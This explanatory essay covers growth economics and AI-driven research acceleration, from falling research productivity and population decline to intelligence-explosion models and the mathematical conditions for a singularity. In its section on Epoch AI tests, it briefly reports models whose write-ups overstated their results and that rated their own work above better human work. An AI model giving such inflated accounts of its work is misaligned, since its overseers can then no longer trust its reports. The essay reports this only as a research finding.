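The dispute is partly about how to measure progress. A chapter published by the OECD uses corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields grew from roughly 100 bushels per acre to 150, that annual gain went from 1.5% of the yield to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would conclude that ideas had become harder to find, while someone who counts bushels would conclude that the same research effort produced the same gain each year. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, which draws mainly on agriculture, Alston and Pardey (2022) also object to measuring ideas so that a constant flow of them has to produce constant percentage growth.

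Growth is slower than exponential by both measures. If a constant amount of research adds the same number of bushels every year, then β = 1 and p = 0, so growth is linear. The number of researchers would still have to grow for progress to remain exponential, though more slowly than if β were 3.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from the growth that follows, so anything that keeps good ideas from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues measured ideas and growth separately by matching American patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

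Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 1%, its patents increased by about 0.26% in the late 1970s and 0.48% in the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken, but the part of growth that patents did not explain got smaller. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Older studies had found falling patents per researcher, but many covered only manufacturers or firms listed on the stock market, which produce a shrinking share of American patents.

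Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because the most important ideas may never be patented. Still, their results make it harder to treat β = 3 as a measure of how quickly knowledge runs out. Part of it may reflect weak competition, regulation or slow copying between firms, which governments could change. Until they do, the same growth in living standards will keep requiring more research.

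### Recent growth and its temporary sources

The long-run formula also describes recent decades poorly. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, breaks this growth down by source, using a version of the law in which 1% population growth eventually yields income growth of a third of a percent.

| Source of US growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
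|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education per worker | 0.5 |
| Better use of workers' talents and of capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Population growth contributed less than a fifth of growth, but the other four sources can't continue indefinitely. The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%, and people can't spend their entire lives in school. As these sources run out, growth should fall towards what population growth alone supports, about 0.3% a year if the population grows by 1%.

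So a country can appear to have escaped the population limit for generations while it uses up these reserves. It is hard to say how much is left. Most people live in countries where few have had the chance to do research, and bringing more of them into research could keep the number of researchers worldwide growing long after the world's population stops growing.

### When the population shrinks

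The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at about 80%. It projects an increase from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. Average growth until the peak would be about 0.4% a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has to grow by more than 5% a year to keep economic growth steady.

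*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens after population peaks. Earlier models assumed a constant or growing population, but women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, which eventually means fewer people. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, the same law implies that knowledge approaches a ceiling. Income per person then stagnates while the population slowly approaches zero, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

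The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. Suppose that everyone contributes to new ideas and the population falls by 1% a year. All future generations together will do as much research as today's population would do in 100 years. With λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, this raises A³ by a factor of 4, so A never rises more than 59% above its current level. With other plausible values of λ and β, the final gain could be as high as 90%. If the population shrinks by only 0.5% a year, future research adds up to 200 years of today's effort, and technology ends up 91% higher with λ = 1 and β = 3.

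With a constant population, however small, progress in this model slows but has no ceiling, as in the worked example. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, income reaches only 2.7 times its present level, even if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0). If they do, the ceiling is considerably lower.

Jones then lets families decide how many children to have. Parents weigh the costs and benefits to themselves, but any ideas their children have will benefit everyone, so families choose fewer children than would be best for society. A subsidy for having children could restore growth in both population and income, a path Jones calls the "Expanding Cosmos". But in the model, the subsidy comes too late if society waits until technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year. By then there is so much knowledge per person that ideas from extra people add very little, and even the best policy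 leads to the Empty Planet.

These results describe a possible mechanism, and Jones says they are not a forecast. In the UN's central projection, population falls much more slowly at the end of this century than the 1% a year in the example. Groups with large families may become a larger share of the population, and longer lives would also slow the decline. Jones adds that artificial intelligence might produce enough ideas to make up for the shrinking population.

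### The argument for a human ceiling on AI

If AI systems could do the work of researchers, the size of the human population would limit progress much less. There are several arguments that AI systems will still depend on people, because people supply something that AI needs and cannot produce for itself.

Data is one thing that could keep AI progress limited by people. Language models learn first from text that people wrote, and there is no obvious reason why a system trained to predict what people write would become much better than the best of them. The supply of good text is also limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of high-quality data among the possible limits on AI, but also cites work suggesting that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data.

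The data argument is weakest for tasks where success can be checked automatically. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Models can be trained in mathematics and programming in a similar way, because a computer can check a proof or run a test.

Human judgement is harder to replace. Much of research is choosing a question, noticing which result matters and deciding when to abandon an approach. No automatic test covers these choices, so developers have to train models on the opinions of human graders, who cannot reliably reward insights they fail to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason AI agents might help with some parts of research but not others. In that case, human labour would become the scarce input, and each addition of computing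 power for AI agents would yield less than the last, because the extra agents would all depend on the same few people.

On this view people also have to steer AI systems by setting the goal, noticing when a system has misunderstood it, and intervening. The output of AI research would then grow with the number and ability of the people available to steer, much as in Jones's law.

### Evidence from mathematics and from AI research

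The Riemann hypothesis is one of the hardest tests of the data argument. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Generations of leading mathematicians failed to prove it before an AI-assisted proof settled the question in November 2026.

Nobody had written a proof before, so no model could have copied this one from its training data. The result is strong evidence that AI is not limited to what people have already worked out. It is weaker evidence about AI's judgement, because a person had chosen the problem 167 years earlier, mathematicians agreed that it was important, and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct. Most research comes with far less guidance about which problems to choose and whether the answers are right.

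Models did less well in two tests by the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

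The models could run an experiment and measure whether training had improved, so the lack of an automatic test can't be the whole explanation for their failure. They lacked an idea nearly as good as the human one. However, a single method is a narrow sample of AI research.

Epoch's second test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), used tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders compared the results by hand with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of six recent models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

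On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are the failures of judgement we would expect if there were a human ceiling. But the best model scored 82%, so it had most of what the work required, and a test at one date cannot show whether the remaining gap is permanent or the next few models will close it. There would be evidence for a ceiling only if later models kept failing in the same way while improving at everything else.

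The proof and the two tests suggest that AI's abilities are uneven. AI can help settle a well-defined problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, yet still do worse than an ordinary professional when much of the task is deciding what to do. This evidence counts against a general limit on AI at the human level, but such a limit could still exist for research judgement.

### What AI can do and how fast people can use it

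People could also limit progress when AI has no such weakness. If 100 researchers can each check two AI-generated results a week, together they can check about 10,000 a year. A new model that produced much better results, or produced them ten times as fast, would not raise that number. Each result may be better, but the number that anyone can rely on grows only with the number of people checking.

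Cunningham and colleagues call research and development automatable once AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Companies might keep employing people after that point because new methods spread slowly or regulations require it, so heavy human involvement is weak evidence about what AI could do alone. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, which could reflect weak models, cautious managers or both.

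Only better models can fix a lack of research judgement in AI, but a shortage of human attention can ease without any change in the models if people automate the checking, decide to check less or reorganise their work. Mathematicians can already have a computer verify every step of a formal proof, so they only have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Drug trials can't be automated this way, because someone has to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

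The two limits are connected, however. A model that rates its own mediocre work above better work by people is poorly suited to checking other models, so people have to do the checking. If later models learn to judge research as well as the best human reviewers, they could do most of the checking, and the number of people would limit progress only where experiments take human time or where society insists that a person decide.

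## How AI research could restart hyperbolic growth

Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. If AI systems could do research without human help, a company could add researchers by buying computers or by making its software cheaper to run. The feedback loop between people and ideas broke when richer families began to have fewer children. It could then restart with AI systems in place of people.

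The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

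Cunningham and colleagues dispute the word "unquestionably". Each machine may be a better designer than the last, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose the first machine finds a 10% improvement, its successor 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion happens only if their ability as designers grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

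### AI labour in Jones's law

Jones's law, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), can express this condition exactly. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour L then depends on how much computing power K runs the AI researchers and how efficiently the software uses it:

L = K × A

If a data centre runs 1,000 AI researchers and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000. Putting this into Jones's law gives

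dA/dt = δ(KA)^λ A^(1−β) = δK^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, this is the growth law with p = 1 + λ − β. A constant number of human researchers gave p = 1 − β, so replacing them with AI adds λ to the exponent. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. At r = 1 it is exponential. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as the software improves, even though AI does all the research.

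So automation alone doesn't guarantee hyperbolic growth. Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 3 for the American economy, and with that value and λ = 1, AI researchers would raise p only from −2 to −1. With their value of 0.2 for computer chips, p would be 1.8. But a better chip design adds no researchers until a factory has made the chips, whereas better software can run on existing chips almost at once. Most recent work therefore focuses on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then does more or better software research.

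The equation also assumes that a gain in efficiency has exactly the same effect as the same percentage of extra researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers two cases. When new software lets AI systems run on less computing power, the assumption holds, because the same chips can run proportionally more of them. When new software lets a company train more capable systems with the same computing power, the company gets better researchers instead of more of them, and any figure for how many extra researchers that improvement equals is a guess.

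*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects any fixed exchange rate between the number of researchers and their ability. If one existed, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. If the paper is right, the loop could be weaker or stronger than the equation implies. Extra copies of a mediocre AI researcher may add much less than the equation assumes, while a more able one may add much more.

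Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also estimate how large the first AI workforce might be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

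### An explosion in 19 months

For the feedback loop, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives p = 1.39. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates for training AI models. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Software efficiency | Growth rate compared with the start |
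|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| 4th | 2.0 months | 12.6 | 16 | 2.9 times |
| 8th | 21 days | 16.8 | 256 | 8.7 times |
| 10th | 12 days | 17.7 | 1,024 | 15 times |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 | 1.05 million | 223 times |

After about 17 months, the growth rate is ten times its starting value, and progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks. The doubling times form a series with a finite sum, 4.5/(1 − 0.763), which is 19 months. The equation gives infinite efficiency at that date, so it must stop holding by then. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the growth rate before any acceleration, the equation reaches infinity after 16.6 months.

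These figures are measured from the point when AI can do all the research, so they don't predict a calendar date. They also require the two exponents to stay the same while software becomes several hundred times as efficient, since a tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

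The timing is more sensitive to the exponents' values than the direction is. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up then takes 32 months and the singularity comes after 36. If the exponents are swapped, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, each doubling takes 31% longer than the one before, and the first nine doublings take more than twelve years instead of 17 months.

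### Estimates of the returns to research effort

The values in this example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI article in which Ho and Whitfill tried to measure r in three fields. They compared how fast software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. If efficiency quadruples while research effort doubles, r is 2, and if both double, r is 1.

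For research effort, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. For software, they used existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end was just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1, so the loop could fade out there.

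A count of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models, for example, rely on a technique from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the work behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried measuring effort using OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled. These figures put r at about 0.96, so changing the measure of effort is enough to move r across the threshold.

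OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Counting that effort would raise r. On the output side, the estimates of software progress give only an average rate, which Ho and Whitfill had to assume was constant. They also consider the separate values of λ and β unreliable. A λ above 1 is hard to believe because some researchers duplicate others' work. Errors in the two exponents might partly cancel out in the ratio, but the 17-month calculation depends on the separate values.

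Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* used a similar comparison and also found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. This agreement strengthens the evidence only slightly, because both studies measure effort with rough proxies such as the number of researchers or papers.

Chan and colleagues treat the evidence as preliminary and list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. During the period studied, companies were rapidly increasing the computing power used to train models. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, give large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and small gains when it uses little. If computing power stopped growing, such improvements would help less, and r would be lower than the historical figure. On the other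 hand, most estimates cover only the first stage of training and omit later refinements and better tools. Including these would raise r.

The law may also fail at these speeds. Economists have tested it on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, not on a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. Ho and Whitfill note that the law implies infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence.

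### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them. If the supply is fixed, millions of extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments, or they might design better experiments and learn more from small ones. The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies raise the amount they use per employee by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either eventually stops progress.

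*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives what each case means for the loop. The table applies the paper's conditions to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with a weight of two-thirds for computing power.

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion | Result with these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β | 1.40 is greater than 1.01, so growth explodes |
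| Exactly 1 | One-third of λ is greater than β | 0.47 is less than 1.01, so growth slows |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find | β is positive, so growth slows |

In the middle case, adding AI researchers without more computing power still helps, but less. Ho and Whitfill calculate that the same penalty would divide each of their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1.

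To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are easy to substitute for each other. When they counted near-frontier experiments, each roughly the size of a leading model's training run, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

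The same history supports opposite conclusions depending on whether we use the price of computing power or the price of a frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, as happens when a cheap input replaces an expensive one. But leading models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on computing power, as they would if staff could not do without the experiments.

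It is hard to tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, each company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. The baseline estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it dropped to 0.89, just low enough for computing power to block an explosion.

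Forethought suggests that better algorithms could get around the obstacle by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms make the leading models better, so the number of experiments at the new frontier doesn't change. A better way to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones could help. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, and continued gains of this kind would weaken the bottleneck.

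Even a real bottleneck may not limit progress until after a large speedup. Tom Davidson illustrates this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster than today. This rules out a mathematical singularity, but at that speed, a year of progress at today's rate would take about twelve days.

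### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The calculations so far assume that AI does all software research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could start to accelerate itself earlier, while people still do part of the work. Their condition for "self-sustaining acceleration" is that progress in AI capability speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale.

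The condition is that the product of three effects exceeds 1. More research effort improves software, better software raises the index, and a higher index makes research more productive. For the first effect, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each 1% of extra effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. For the second, they use the relationship between the index and training compute, which implies that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop then keeps going only if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

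The actual gain seems to have been about 9% per point, compounded. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that the benefit was close to nothing at the start of the period. On that assumption, productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points, but it would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

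Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true value would be further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful for research, and the latest points probably brought larger gains than the earliest ones. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would then fall to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the gap between the estimated gain and the threshold is small compared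 with the errors in the evidence.

Even if AI research crossed the threshold for hyperbolic growth, the acceleration might not last long. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would reduce the total computing power needed by slightly less than half. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could also improve the other process. AI might also get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including parts of AI research, but improve more slowly at the broader work that most of the economy needs.

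According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), shared improvements could make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. An estimate based on one company's data could miss this industry-wide effect.

### From AI software to the whole economy

A much larger loop includes the production of goods. Software that does more useful work raises output, and people can invest the extra output in chips, power stations and laboratories, so computing power can grow too. This loop is slower than a software-only loop, but each part has to contribute less for growth to accelerate.

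In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At that pace the economy would double in about two years and eight months. His case depends on AI that can replace people in both ordinary production and research. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and still more output.

Standard growth models give the same result for a different reason. Adding machines to an economy with a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because eventually there are too few workers to operate them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears. Davidson found that a wide range of models built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough.

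Forecasters without such models in mind expected much slower growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert gave at least 90% odds that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey gave growth figures only for the twentieth century and included no questions about advanced AI. Davidson considered the objections that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively and that some tasks may resist automation, and concluded that explosive growth was "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation highly plausible if population growth slowed and AI did not replace researchers.

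Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made the economic condition more precise. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when all capital, including AI workers, increases by 1%. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

r + α > 1

For American technology as a whole, r is about 0.32, far too low for research to sustain an acceleration by itself. But if AI can do every job, a second copy of every factory, office and worker should double output, which makes α equal to 1. Permanently doubling investment would then eventually double the capital stock and improve technology by about 25%, raising output 2.5-fold instead of twofold because every copy can use the new ideas. Even with weaker returns to capital, growth would be hyperbolic as long as α stayed above 0.68.

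Explosive growth might not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how many AI workers an economy could afford if research stopped completely. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on a rough estimate of the computation done by a human brain and the hardware prices of the time. An economy that invested at least 20% of its output could then build AI workers and equipment fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. Many Western countries have saved that share of their output. The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that an AI worker can do everything the average American worker does, including physical work.

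Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a temporary version, in which AI takes over a large share of jobs within a few years, causing a one-time surge in output. After reviewing nine objections, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation is among the objections they take most seriously, though blocking growth for long would probably require lasting cooperation between countries with strong incentives to stop cooperating. Land and energy could also run short, but Erdil and Besiroglu found few arguments that showed how soon such shortages would matter.

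The most general model so far, from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), combines both loops. In it, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these effects together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could overcome them alone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money, saying that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually brings in more than a dollar of output.

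In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate didn't prevent the singularity as long as automation spread quickly enough.

Besides the 5%, the simulation requires the complete automation of software research, which AI has not achieved, so the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity would come. The result also depends on how strongly better AI raises output and how much of that output goes back into research. Cunningham and colleagues count five such links that their model would need before they could test the wider loop, and current data allow only rough estimates of most.

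## Why faster growth need not end in a singularity

Under the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result is specific to the power law. Under other equations, the percentage growth rate can rise forever without a singularity. Such paths become much more likely once a model includes the time it takes to build each new AI system.

### Between the exponential and the hyperbola

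Ord's simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate equals the logarithm of A. This rate rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but the rate rises too slowly to produce a singularity. Squaring A always takes the same amount of time, so going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, and therefore infinite time. If the right-hand side were A² instead, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time.

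The general test adds up the time A spends at each level. If A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

taken from the starting level to infinity. If f(A) is always positive and this total is finite, there is a singularity.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same boundary years earlier. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce new knowledge at a rate set by their total power. If that power is proportional to existing knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If knowledge improves each computer and also increases the number of computers, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and there is a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found an equation that gives faster than exponential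 growth without a singularity. If the rate at which knowledge (A) increases is proportional to A(1 + log A) instead of A, knowledge follows a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the factor (1 + log A) is squared, there is a singularity again.

The table compares these equations, with A starting at 1 and initially growing by 3% a year in each. All logarithms are natural.

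| dA/dt | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03A | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 20.1 |
| 0.03A(1 + log A) | 1.42 | 2.28 | 4.30 | 194 million |
| 0.03A² | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.0 | infinite since year 33.3 |
| 0.03A(1 + log A)² | 1.54 | 4.48 | 8,103 | infinite since year 33.3 |

After ten years, the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by less than 1%, although only the hyperbola ends in a singularity. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow super-exponentially but stay finite at every date.

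Although Ray Kurzweil is the best-known popular advocate of a technological singularity, he preferred the A log A equation for this reason. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec that Ord quotes, he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world", and he thought double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data. The equation could also plausibly describe AI researchers who each benefit slightly from the others' work. If A is the number of researchers, each one's output might rise with the logarithm of A. But the range of equations between the exponential and the hyperbola is narrow, and a little duplicated work could push growth out of it. Ord says growth in this range would be little more than a footnote if AI improved continuously.

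### Improvement in rounds

AI improves in steps. A company designs a system, trains it, tests it and then uses it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics.

Suppose that each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version of this equation would reach infinity, but here A is finite after every round, because a finite number of finite gains always has a finite sum. Faster-growing gains don't change that. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before some date, and Ord proves that it occurs exactly when

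- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up without limit.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other, as two of his examples show. In both, the first round takes a month and A starts at 1.

Whether a curve has a singularity has very little to do with how fast it rises before then. In one loop, the nth round takes 1/n of a month and multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, in just over two months, A has 620 digits. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so infinitely many rounds would take forever and there is no singularity. In another loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, which rises to about 3 over the same two months. But infinitely many of these rounds take only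 100.6 months in total, so A reaches infinity after about eight years and five months.

The classic model of shrinking rounds comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and that the speed of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial. Once artificial computer scientists match the whole human community, the cost halves in two years. How soon the model reaches infinity then depends on how much people spend on more machines. In the highest-spending case, one year's budget would buy the equivalent of the human community at starting prices, and the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes 21.51 years.

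In Ord's simplified version of the idea, each round doubles the speed of computers, and the AI researchers that run on them finish the next round in half the time. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The table compares this loop with the same loop when no round can take less than a month.

| Rounds completed | Speed of computers | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
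|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | two minutes short of 48 | 61.5 |

The two loops are indistinguishable for almost four years. The unrestricted loop then completes infinitely many rounds by month 48, while the restricted one settles into ordinary exponential growth of one doubling a month, or 4,096-fold a year.

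A singularity doesn't require each round to take half as long as the last. Moravec realised that computers would not even need to improve exponentially. If the first round took two years and the nth generation of machines were n² times as fast as the first, speed would become infinite in about 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, there would be no singularity.

### When rounds stop getting shorter

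Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new technology for printing chips can take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research. If the model stayed the same, the gains would probably run out soon.

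Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth depends on the gain per round. It becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. If that percentage keeps rising, growth is super-exponential but still doesn't reach a singularity. A continuous equation with a fixed delay doesn't produce a singularity either, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) extends this result to a model with random shocks.

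The calculation in which software efficiency became infinite after 19 months assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. If a round took at least a month, it would have to multiply efficiency by more than 200 billion to match the pace of the twentieth doubling. Doubling times can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more, but only shorter rounds can lead to a singularity. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, likewise notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that the cost of checking new systems may rise.

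If an explosion happens, Ord expects it to go through several phases. Growth is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. It finally levels off as A approaches one of several possible ceilings.
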